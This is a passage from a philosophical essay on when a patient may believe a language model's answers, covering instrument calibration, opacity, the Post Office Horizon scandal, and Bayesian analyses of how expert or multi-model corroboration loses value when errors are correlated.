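The check need not be safe by itself. A hurried doctor and a fallible model may together give the patient a safe belief if she accepts the diagnosis only when they agree and they tend to go wrong in different circumstances. Their agreement does not protect her well if the same cause would mislead both. When they disagree, she avoids a false belief but has no diagnosis.

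The check can also happen before the patient sees the answer. A newspaper's readers know the lottery result without checking it because the staff took care before printing it. Similarly, a hospital could withhold any paragraph whose figures didn't match the laboratory's record, and a patient who read the rest would be protected against that error without doing anything herself.

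## Whether instrument readings are more reliable than AI statements

A hospital that withholds any paragraph whose figures don't match the laboratory's record treats the laboratory's analyser as a better source than the language model. Premise 5 of the argument for corroboration would justify this. The premise is that calibration gives people grounds to believe instruments, and that they lack those grounds for AI systems. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known standards to establish its error. Machine-learning researchers use the word differently, calling a model well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another.

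### Why anyone believes a thermometer

Two chemists in different laboratories measure the melting point of aspirin, and both get 135°C. Nagarjuna (2026), in *From Truth to Trust*, asks why they agree. They agree largely because the height of a mercury column varies regularly with temperature, a relation that can be written T = f(h). If mercury expanded at random, nobody could build a thermometer from it. Instrument makers discover such a regularity, build a device that shields it from other influences, and mark the device at known temperatures.

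Investigators also had to establish the temperatures they used to calibrate thermometers. Nagarjuna draws on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, according to which early investigators had no true temperature to check against. They compared mercury, alcohol and air thermometers with one another, and with the freezing and boiling points of water, until they had a coherent scale. So people can calibrate an instrument without already having a perfect one.

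Sam, the father whose thermometer showed that his daughter's temperature was 38.2°C, has several grounds for believing the reading:

- **A physical relation.** The child's heat makes the mercury expand.
- **Calibration.** Somebody has compared thermometers of this type with a standard.
- **A stated error.** If the maker gives it as 0.1°C either way, her temperature is between 38.1 and 38.3°C.
- **A limited domain.** The thermometer measures one quantity over a short range, and nobody asks it about anything else.
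- **Accountable makers.** A company has to answer for thermometers that misread.

Sam does not need to understand the physical relation, and perhaps nobody needs to. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that scientists used mercury thermometers for a long time simply because the mercury's expansion closely matched the temperature. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. An AI system that nobody fully understands is not automatically less reliable than Galileo's telescope.

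### How many of these grounds AI systems have

Some classifiers label lumps in ultrasound images of the thyroid as harmless or suspicious. Sound waves physically connect each image to a lump, but training determines how the label depends on the image, and the developers may not know which features matter. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours. When they placed a printed copy in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. It is still not entirely clear why this works. A thermometer left on a radiator also misleads people, but they know why its reading is too high and can move it.

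The language model is less directly connected to the patient's thyroid. It receives only what she types, and its answer may depend on her hormone levels or just on what is common among tired people.

The classifier does better than a language model on calibration. Developers can run it on images of lumps that surgeons later removed and pathologists examined, and count its mistakes. A hospital could test a language model on thyroid cases in the same way, but the result would be little evidence of how well the model answers questions about heart disease or tax law.

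Even for the classifier, testing provides less assurance than calibration does for a thermometer. An engineer who has checked a thermometer at 36, 38 and 40°C can rely on it at 37 and 39, because mercury expands smoothly. Testing a classifier on ten thousand images gives no comparable assurance about the next one, because two images that look alike to a person can receive different labels. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, makes the related point that calibration of instruments that learn from data may describe their performance only on data like those used to test them.

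The stated errors of instruments and AI systems also cover different things. A thermometer maker's figure of 0.1°C applies to every reading under normal conditions. A classifier's error rate is an average over many images, so a doctor can learn from it how often the labels are wrong but not which ones. Developers can add a confidence score to each label, but Žliobaitė warns that a single number can reflect very different problems. A low score might come from a noisy image or a lump unlike any in the training data, and a high score might be wrong. For language models, even the average error rate changes from one version to the next.

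A thermometer's limits are usually visible, since the mercury cannot rise past the end of the tube. A classifier that labels lumps in scans as harmless or suspicious also has a limited domain, but unless its developers add a check, it will give a photograph of a cat one of the same two labels. Subtle mismatches are more serious, such as when a new scanner produces slightly darker images. A general language model hardly has a limited domain, since people can ask it anything.

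As for accountable makers, a company that sells the classifier for one purpose can vouch for how well it serves that purpose, but the developer of a general language model could hardly do so for every question users might ask. Žliobaitė adds that computer scientists often build and test the systems that read medical images, while the doctors who adopt them have little access to the training data or to information about how the systems fail elsewhere. Updates add to the difficulty because two systems sold under one name may differ in their training, so a hospital's tests of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

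### Why a good test score may not be enough

Duede presents the most detailed case that the usual grounds for relying on instruments do not cover deep learning. Deep learning, which passes numbers through many successive layers of calculation, is the method behind most current image classifiers and language models. Duede argues that no familiar kind of justification explains why scientists can rely on such systems, without denying that they can be justified in doing so.

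Deep learning's overall track record is no help in judging whether a model is reliable, because nobody has a list of all the failed attempts. A particular model's score on cases it did not see in training is more relevant, but it supports predictions about new cases only if they resemble the ones in the test. In many fields, extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test can miss important ones. Training can also produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave quite differently in use. Scientists can't see what each model has learned, so they can't discard the bad ones on that basis.

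Duede then considers two kinds of instrument, a Geiger counter and a deep learning model. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose from a gas, the electric field drives that electron into other atoms, and the resulting cascade produces a measurable charge. At the right voltage, the laws of physics require this to happen. A deep learning model is a mathematical function. It needs a computer to run at a useful speed, but its accuracy does not come from the physics of the chip.

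Scientists rely on computer simulations, which are also mathematical. To predict how a double pendulum will swing, for instance, they program a computer to approximate the solution in small steps. They know why the approximation works and when it breaks down. With deep learning, they know how numbers pass from layer to layer, but not what general rules, if any, those numbers represent. Duede noted in 2022 that the methods for interpreting these models mostly showed how an output changes when the input changes slightly. Better interpretability methods would weaken that assessment.

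The last comparison is with experts. A physicist may believe a theorem she cannot prove because the mathematician who proved it is respected and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These are good reasons only because somebody has examined the proof. Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in that way. Duede concludes that belief in these models needs a new type of justification, and expects it to come from studying them through observation and experiment, much as scientists study nature.

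The contrast with physical instruments is weaker for a classifier attached to a scanner. The classifier alone has no contact with the lump, but the scanner and classifier together do. A digital thermometer likewise combines a sensor with a program that converts an electrical signal into degrees. Nagarjuna similarly describes an MRI scanner, whose coils pick up signals that several rounds of calculation turn into a picture. An AI component adds another layer, which people have to calibrate by asking how developers trained it, on what data and with what biases. Unlike the AI component, the thermometer's program is simple enough for an engineer to know what it does between the tested points.

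Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that patients do better on them, even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Duede's doubts about track records might also seem to count against this practice. Nagarjuna counts a randomised trial as a kind of calibrated procedure, since random allocation and concealment of who gets the drug remove particular sources of error. Duede could reply that a trial may mislead doctors about patients unlike the participants. Doctors rightly worry about this, but they know enough biology to guess which differences matter, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, whereas nobody has an equally good list of the differences that matter for a language model.

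### Who answers for an opaque instrument

Koskinen's objection is about people. Like Álvarez and Espinosa, Koskinen holds that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, and calls this the "necessary trust view". Training, peer review and careful records help keep scientists honest, so the trust is not blind. Ordinary instruments don't pose a problem for this view, because a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust somebody who does.

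The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two kinds of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if she could never know all of this, given the kind of being she is. The laboratory's analyser is opaque to the patient only in the ordinary sense, since she could study biochemistry. Koskinen argues that many AI systems are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers. A scientist who relies on such a system therefore cannot base that reliance on trust in a colleague who fully understands it and can take informed responsibility for it.

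Koskinen considers several accounts of how scientists can rely on opaque instruments. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if there is good evidence that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from checking the program and its output, varying its assumptions, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Koskinen agrees that scientists work this way but objects that the account doesn't address who is responsible. Other philosophers treat a scientist and her instrument as one extended agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the scientist to be able to monitor the instrument, which she cannot do if it is essentially opaque. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but the scientist then has to take responsibility for a process she cannot oversee.

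Galileo's telescope is a difficult case for Koskinen's account. Nobody at the time knew enough about refraction to fully understand how the telescope worked, so other astronomers had no such person to trust. Koskinen could reply that this was ordinary opacity, which later scientists removed, but their discoveries couldn't help Galileo's contemporaries. Someone at the time could still vouch for tests of the telescope, such as pointing it at a distant building and walking over to compare.

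Humphreys regarded computer simulations as essentially opaque because no one could follow so many calculations. Duede finds this opacity harmless because each calculation follows principles that mathematicians understand. If Duede is right, opacity matters mainly when it hides the conditions under which a process goes wrong. A developer who could state those conditions for a classifier, and take responsibility for that statement, would provide most of what the necessary trust view requires, even if the rest of the process remained opaque.

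The problem of many hands currently makes that difficult. Žliobaitė observes that large scientific collaborations also divide labour, but that their members can, at least in principle, defend the claims they put their names to. With a learned instrument, a good benchmark score may replace anyone's judgement that the result deserves belief.

### What kind of belief the patient acquires

Philosophers have also asked whether a belief that comes from a chatbot is instrument-based or testimony-based. The answer could affect which standard the belief has to meet. A person forms an instrument-based belief by relying on an instrument's reading, and a testimony-based belief by relying on what a speaker says. According to Ernest Sosa, an instrument-based belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the person has some basis for assuming that it is, such as its past success or what others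 have told her.

Freiman (*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, 2023) argues that beliefs acquired from a conversational AI fit neither accounts of instruments nor accounts of testimony. Accounts of instruments deal with signs, such as the needle of a fuel gauge, whose position depends on the amount of fuel in the tank. They barely address sources that produce sentences. Accounts of testimony cover sentences, but most assume a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposes a further category, technology-based beliefs, for cases where a non-human source produces content in ordinary language.

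It isn't obvious that the language should make so much difference, since a talking thermometer that announces "38.2 degrees" supports Sam's belief just as well as one that displays the number. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman introduces a new category, technology-based beliefs, without working out when they are justified.

Iizuka proposes that whether a source is a testifier or an instrument depends on how the user regards its output. A user who takes the output at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who treats it as a sign to interpret regards it as an instrument. For example, someone who always sets her clock ten minutes fast can see 1:55 on it and know that it is about 1:45. People can also be instruments in this sense. Iizuka imagines a man who sees every colour reversed and says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied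 him can conclude that it is blue.

Iizuka found a similar use for ChatGPT, which tended to choose the wrong Japanese word when translating "defeat" as a technical term in philosophy. A translator who knows about this error can correct it. On this account, an instrument doesn't have to be accurate, but it has to be stable and its user has to know how to correct for its errors, so a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

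For users who take statements at face value, Iizuka offers a simple model of how well they can filter out the false ones. Suppose a proportion *a* of the AI system's statements are true, and the user classifies true and false statements correctly with probability *b*. The probability that a statement she accepts is true is then:

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If only 60 per cent of the statements are true but the user judges them correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of those she accepts are true. The patient has no medical training. If her judgments are no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5 and 60 per cent of the statements she accepts are true, the same as if she had not filtered them.

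The translator cannot solve this by treating the model as an instrument, because she doesn't know what to correct for. Iizuka points out that millions of people use the same chatbot and can share what they learn about its habits, which no one could do with an individual human speaker. That is an advantage, but an update may change those habits. If the translator kept correcting an error that the developers had removed, she would introduce new ones.

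### Presuming that the computer is right

The comparison so far has assumed that the instrument has been properly tested and that its makers answer for it. Courts have sometimes wrongly assumed the same of machines. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches, many of which were run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmasters liable and demanded that they cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

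Faults in the Post Office's Horizon software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. According to a news report, *Government review use digital evidence courts following Post Office scandal*, more than 900 subpostmasters faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who lost the case and went bankrupt. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

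For some years before Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working properly before an English criminal court could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly reports that this rule follows a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The government's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not.

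In principle, this presumption is easy to challenge. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, explains that if a defendant produces even modest evidence of a fault, the side relying on the computer has to prove that it was reliable. But a subpostmaster saw only the totals on a screen. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and technical records that contained the evidence of faults.

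People disagree about how much harm the presumption did. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, mentions the view that the presumption effectively reversed the burden of proof, but its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. In a statement carried by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said a new rule would give no further protection against them. Both explanations may be partly right, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a system works has less reason to look for its faults, and so finds less to disclose.

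Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. An early version would have restored section 69 (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*). A later version would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad. In Germany, for example, systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output.

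Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. The government preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure and guidance for prosecutors. Arbuthnot complained that this left the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill has since become law, as UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) shows.

Restoring section 69 would not have dealt with AI well either. Its test was whether the computer was operating properly, and a language model that invents a reference may be operating as it usually does. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* similarly argues that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date for systems whose outputs are uncertain.

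Horizon was not an AI system. Programmers could read its code, so it was not opaque in the way Koskinen has in mind, and people at Fujitsu knew about some of its faults. The courts had accountable experts to trust, but this did not protect the subpostmasters. For a source to deserve belief, someone has to look for its errors and report them to the people they affect, not merely be able to understand it.

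Breath test results can become unusable in court when one calibration step is skipped. New Jersey's police used the Alcotest to estimate drivers' blood alcohol from their breath. To calibrate it, they fed it vapour from heated alcohol solutions of known strength. The amount of alcohol in the vapour depends on the temperature, so the procedure included a temperature check with a thermometer traceable to the national standard. In 2016 prosecutors accused a state police sergeant of skipping this check and certifying that he had done it. Two years later, in State v. Cassidy, the state's Supreme Court ruled that courts could not use results from devices calibrated without the check, which affected more than 20,000 tests. Many of those readings may have been accurate, but without the check the state could not show that they were reliable.

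### Accuracy and known error

Average accuracy and knowledge of the error can come apart even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a parent wants to know whether a child has a fever, meaning a temperature of at least 38°C. She has an old thermometer that is never wrong by more than 0.5°C and is wrong by 0.25°C on average. She also has an AI system that estimates temperature from a video of the child's face. It is wrong by 0.1°C in 98 per cent of cases and by 2°C, in either direction, in the other 2 per cent. Its average error is only about half the thermometer's:

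0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 2 ≈ 0.14°C

Now suppose both give 37.3°C. The thermometer reading rules out a fever, because the child's temperature can't be above 37.8°C, but the AI estimate doesn't, because her temperature might be 39.3°C. Thermometer readings are inconclusive only from 37.5°C to just under 38.5°C, and a parent who gets one in that range knows to measure again with something better. AI estimates are inconclusive from 36°C to just under 40°C, which covers nearly every estimate she will see.

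The thermometer is less accurate, but she can more easily tell what to conclude from it. If it always read exactly half a degree too high, she could subtract half a degree to get the right temperature, just as the owner of the fast clock can correct the time. She can't correct the AI system this way because she knows exactly how often it makes a large error, but not when.

Someone who takes many readings and can tolerate an occasional bad one may still prefer the AI system. And if its developers discovered that the large errors occurred only in dim light, the parent could turn on a lamp and would have little reason to keep the thermometer. The AI system would be no more accurate in good light than before, but she would know when to rely on it.

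Premise 5 is therefore right about the patient and her language model as things stand. She has no measured error for its answers about thyroids and no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. But the premise is wrong if it means that people can never have such grounds for relying on AI systems, or that they always have them for instruments. A hospital could keep a set of thyroid cases with established diagnoses, run the model on them after every update, and offer its answers only to patients with similar histories, much as a laboratory checks its analyser against known samples. The model might still give a bad answer for an unusual history, because nothing guarantees that it behaves smoothly between the tested cases. Until someone does this work, a doctor could reasonably prefer a cruder test with a known error to the model's answer, even if the model is right more often.

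## What an independent second source adds

Premise 6 of the argument for corroboration is that independent human experts can supply the grounds for belief that an AI system lacks. If a patient doubts a model's diagnosis, she can ask a doctor. How much she learns when the doctor agrees depends on how often the doctor is right, and on whether the doctor would have agreed even if the model had been wrong.

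### Why agreement supports a claim

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. A sensible listener might not believe any one of them alone, but may well believe them together, because they would be unlikely to all make up the same story by coincidence.

*Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) distinguishes two theses in Lewis's work. The positive thesis is that agreement between independent reports raises the probability of what they report, and the negative thesis is that this happens only if each report has some credibility of its own. Some coherentists, who hold that beliefs gain support by fitting together, had hoped that agreement could make a story believable even if none of the witnesses was credible alone. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a blog post, recounts the simple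 objection that combining two witnesses with no credibility still gives no credibility. For instance, people who guess the results of coin tosses agree just as often when they are both wrong as when they are both right.

Poston (2021) reports in *Coherence & Confirmation* that several philosophers have proved versions of the negative thesis under certain conditions. Two of them, Bovens and Hartmann, describe coherence in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* as a property that raises confidence in a set of reports when the sources are independent and partially reliable.

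"Independent" needs a careful definition because two good doctors will often agree simply because both are right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer five in six questions correctly must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Two reports are conditionally independent if, given that the claim is true, learning one report does not change the probability of the other, and the same holds given that the claim is false. Such reports may still agree often, but only because each responds to the truth.

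### The value of a second opinion

Suppose the model names a rarer disorder than an underactive thyroid, one that affects 1 per cent of people with the patient's complaints. It affirms 90 per cent of true claims of this kind and 10 per cent of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio:

1/99 × 0.90/0.10 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8.3 per cent. The figure is low because the disorder is rare. Among 100,000 such patients, the model would name it for 900 of the 1,000 who have it, but also for 9,900 of the 99,000 who don't.

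The patient now asks an expert, who agrees with the model. The patient can multiply the odds again, but the second ratio has to take the first report into account. It is how often the expert agrees with the model when the model is right, divided by how often the expert agrees when the model is wrong. If the two sources are conditionally independent, these figures are the expert's ordinary rates of being right and wrong, which in this example are also 90 and 10 per cent.

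| Second source | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1/11 × 0.90/0.10 = 9/11 | 45% |
| Expert who always defers to the AI | 1 | 1 | 1/11 × 1/1 = 1/11 | 8.3% |
| Expert who defers half the time | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1/11 × 0.95/0.55 = 19/121 | 13.6% |

The expert in the last row agrees automatically in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. If the claim is true, she agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95. If it is false, she agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. She therefore accepts half of the model's 9,900 false alarms without examining them. Deferring half the time removes far more than half the benefit of a second source. An independent expert's agreement raises the probability that the claim is true by nearly 37 percentage points, while hers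 raises it by about 5, a seventh as much.

Her disagreement is much more informative than her agreement, because she disagrees only when she has judged for herself. It brings the odds back to 1/11 × 0.05/0.45 = 1/99, as an independent expert's disagreement would. If she noted which cases she had judged for herself, the patient would know whether her agreement raised the probability to 45 per cent or left it unchanged.

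### What the calculation means for premise 4

The model's affirmation made the claim about eight times as probable, raising it to 8.3 per cent before any expert saw it, so it counts as evidence in the broad sense. If the patient had asked the expert first, the expert's word alone would have raised the probability to the same figure. Anyone who dismisses the model's statement as a mere indication because of this figure would have to dismiss the expert's statement too.

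Lewis's negative thesis creates a further difficulty for premise 4. If the model's statement had no evidential weight, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the expert's agreement would leave the patient's probability at 8.3 per cent. The probability reaches 45 per cent only because both reports count. So if the expert corroborates the model's statement rather than replacing it as evidence, that statement must already have supported the claim to some degree.

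A defender of premise 4 can repeat that success rates don't show that a verdict is connected to this particular patient. But the calculation uses only success rates for the expert too, and her verdict may lack that connection if she goes by what is usual instead of examining the patient.

### How a second source loses its independence

An expert who sees the model's answer first may stop judging for herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the extreme example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, however many followers there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, if she is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls her a "non-discriminating reflector".

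An expert who sees the answer first can still be more than a mere reflector. Goldman allows that she may listen to the other source's reasons, look for considerations that would defeat them, and agree only if she finds none. But this check has to be very good to match a separate judgement. If the expert never rejects a correct answer and catches half of the wrong ones, her agreement raises the probability only to 15.4 per cent (in odds, 1/11 × 1/0.5 = 2/11). To raise it to 45 per cent, she would have to catch eight in nine wrong answers.

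Two sources can also be dependent without any contact between them. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, based on how the birds strut. The method is right 90 per cent of the time and nobody misapplies it. If they all judge that a certain chicken is male, their verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's, even if each discovered the method alone. Barnett concludes that a second opinion is completely dependent on the first, and adds nothing to it, if learning the first makes it certain what the second will be.

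Doctors and language models learn from much of the same literature, so they can share its errors. If a textbook gave the wrong threshold for a hormone, a doctor who studied it and a model trained on it could both make the same mistake. Goldman thinks that experts in the same field very commonly share influences, so he rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a novice may assume experts are independent until she learns otherwise. A doctor who feels the patient's neck or orders a scan obtains information that the model never had, but one who only looks up the patient's symptoms in the same textbook may be repeating the model's reasoning.

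The patient might instead ask the same model again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which a model answered each question 50 times. On 77 per cent of difficult science questions, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. For nearly half of those questions, that answer was wrong. Agreement between runs predicted accuracy only weakly.

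A different model helps more, though less than an independent source would. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They give a formula for the probability that both models accept a false claim, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

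*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation for the models' text answers was about 0.25. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, both accept the same one 3.25 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09), compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. If the correlation is the same for true claims, the second model agrees with 92.5 per cent of the first model's correct affirmations and 32.5 per cent of its mistaken ones. The patient's probability then rises to about 21 per cent, less than half of what it would be with an independent second source.

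Choosing a second model from another developer does not reliably reduce how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that pairs from different families made less strongly correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but accepted the same false claims about as often. With one method of reading the verdicts, the rate was 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs. With another method, the rates were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. A less similar model may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

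Adding more models has a limit too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would almost never be wrong when unanimous. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The models were also older than today's.

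More capable models may not make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong. This weakens Lewis's reasoning, which assumes there are many ways to go wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

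People's errors seem to be more varied than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. This gives premise 6 some support, but these studies compare people with people and models with models, whereas the patient needs to know how far her doctor's errors overlap with her model's.

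Barnett shows that agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they have complementary skills, and so rarely make the same mistake, than when they are independent. If an expert was especially good at spotting this model's errors, and agreed with 90 per cent of its correct affirmations but only 5 per cent of its mistaken ones, her agreement would raise the probability that the model was right to 62 per cent (odds of 1/11 × 0.90/0.05 = 18/11).

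### Choosing an expert without being one

The patient also has to decide whose second opinion to accept. Her family doctor may think she has the disorder while a specialist denies it. Goldman asks whether a novice can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another, and considers five kinds of evidence she might have.

She can listen to their arguments, but she cannot tell whether most of the medical premises are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

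A novice can count how many other experts agree with each side, but their agreement may add little if they are merely following someone, as a guru's disciples do. Goldman would not believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replies that dependent opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett's treatment of a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey suggests how much to concede. If a student copies a classmate's answer only after checking that she is good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is. But that evidence comes entirely from the check, so if we already know that he checked and approved of her, his copied answer adds nothing.

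Credentials are a third kind of evidence, though they too reflect what other experts think. An expert's interests are a fourth, and are sometimes easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did.

Goldman thinks that track records, the fifth kind, may be the best. A novice who doesn't know the right answers beforehand can still assess some track records, because some answers become obvious later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient can't judge a prescription in advance, but she can often tell whether people who took the medicine got better faster than people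 who didn't. Goldman admits that novices can get hold of such records only occasionally.

### Why the expert's word needs no corroboration

The argument for corroboration faces a regress. If the patient may not rely on the model's answer until an expert confirms it, why may she rely on the expert's answer before a second expert confirms that?

One answer is that the patient trusts the doctor, which on Faulkner's account can make it reasonable to take the doctor's word at face value. But the patient's trust does not affect how often the doctor approves the model's mistakes. If a trusted doctor always defers to the model, the doctor's agreement still leaves the probability at 8.3 per cent. Non-reductionists could appeal instead to the patient's default right to believe what she hears. But Tyler Burge's version of that principle, which Goldman quotes, covers anything intelligible "that is presented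 as true". Read literally, this includes the model's paragraph as well as the doctor's word. Goldman also points out that such a principle cannot help when two sources contradict each other.

A track record is a better place to stop, because the patient can compare earlier advice with what happened without needing another expert to vouch for it. Goldman adds that experts proven in this way can train and assess others. But an AI system can have a track record too. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, would base trust in AI agents on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct, all of which one could also demand of a doctor.

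The last answer is accountability, which gives a doctor a reason to be careful. But it may also give her a reason to agree with the model if she expects more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly accepting it. Accountability therefore helps end the regress only if it makes her better at telling true claims from false ones.

These answers can all justify relying on some doctors, but none shows that human experts as a class need no corroboration. The calculation suggests instead that whether the patient needs another source depends on how probable the claim already is, what she stands to lose by being wrong, and how much time and money another check would take. In the example, the model's claim is still more likely to be false than true even after an equally good expert has independently confirmed it. If the claim's probability had started at 50 per cent, either source alone would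 have raised it to 90 per cent.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The patient may have reasons of her own. Suppose the disorder usually causes weight gain, but she has lost weight. Philosophers disagree about how she should treat that fact once she has the doctor's verdict. Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that a person who learns what an authority believes should believe it too, and let the authority's belief replace her own reasons. On the rival total evidence view, the authority's verdict is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the others.

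The first argument for preemptionism is that adding one's own reasons would count them twice. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version on which the authority's belief normally results from a better assessment of the layperson's own evidence. In an example from *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a pavement is more likely to be slippery at night because a sprinkler sometimes runs then, but once someone knows that the sprinkler is on, the time of day gives her no further reason to expect a slippery pavement. Likewise, if the doctor knew about the weight loss and allowed for it, the patient should not subtract anything further, but if the patient forgot to mention it, it still counts.

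The second argument, from track records, is that if the doctor is right more often than the patient, any compromise between them seems to make the patient less accurate. That is true if she sometimes follows her own hunch against the doctor's advice, but not if she gives the hunch its proper weight. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, the doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, and the patient's independent hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. The doctor's answer is then about 93 per cent likely to be correct when her hunch agrees with it, and about 86 per cent when it doesn't. She should follow the doctor either way, but she can use her hunch to judge when a further test would be more useful.

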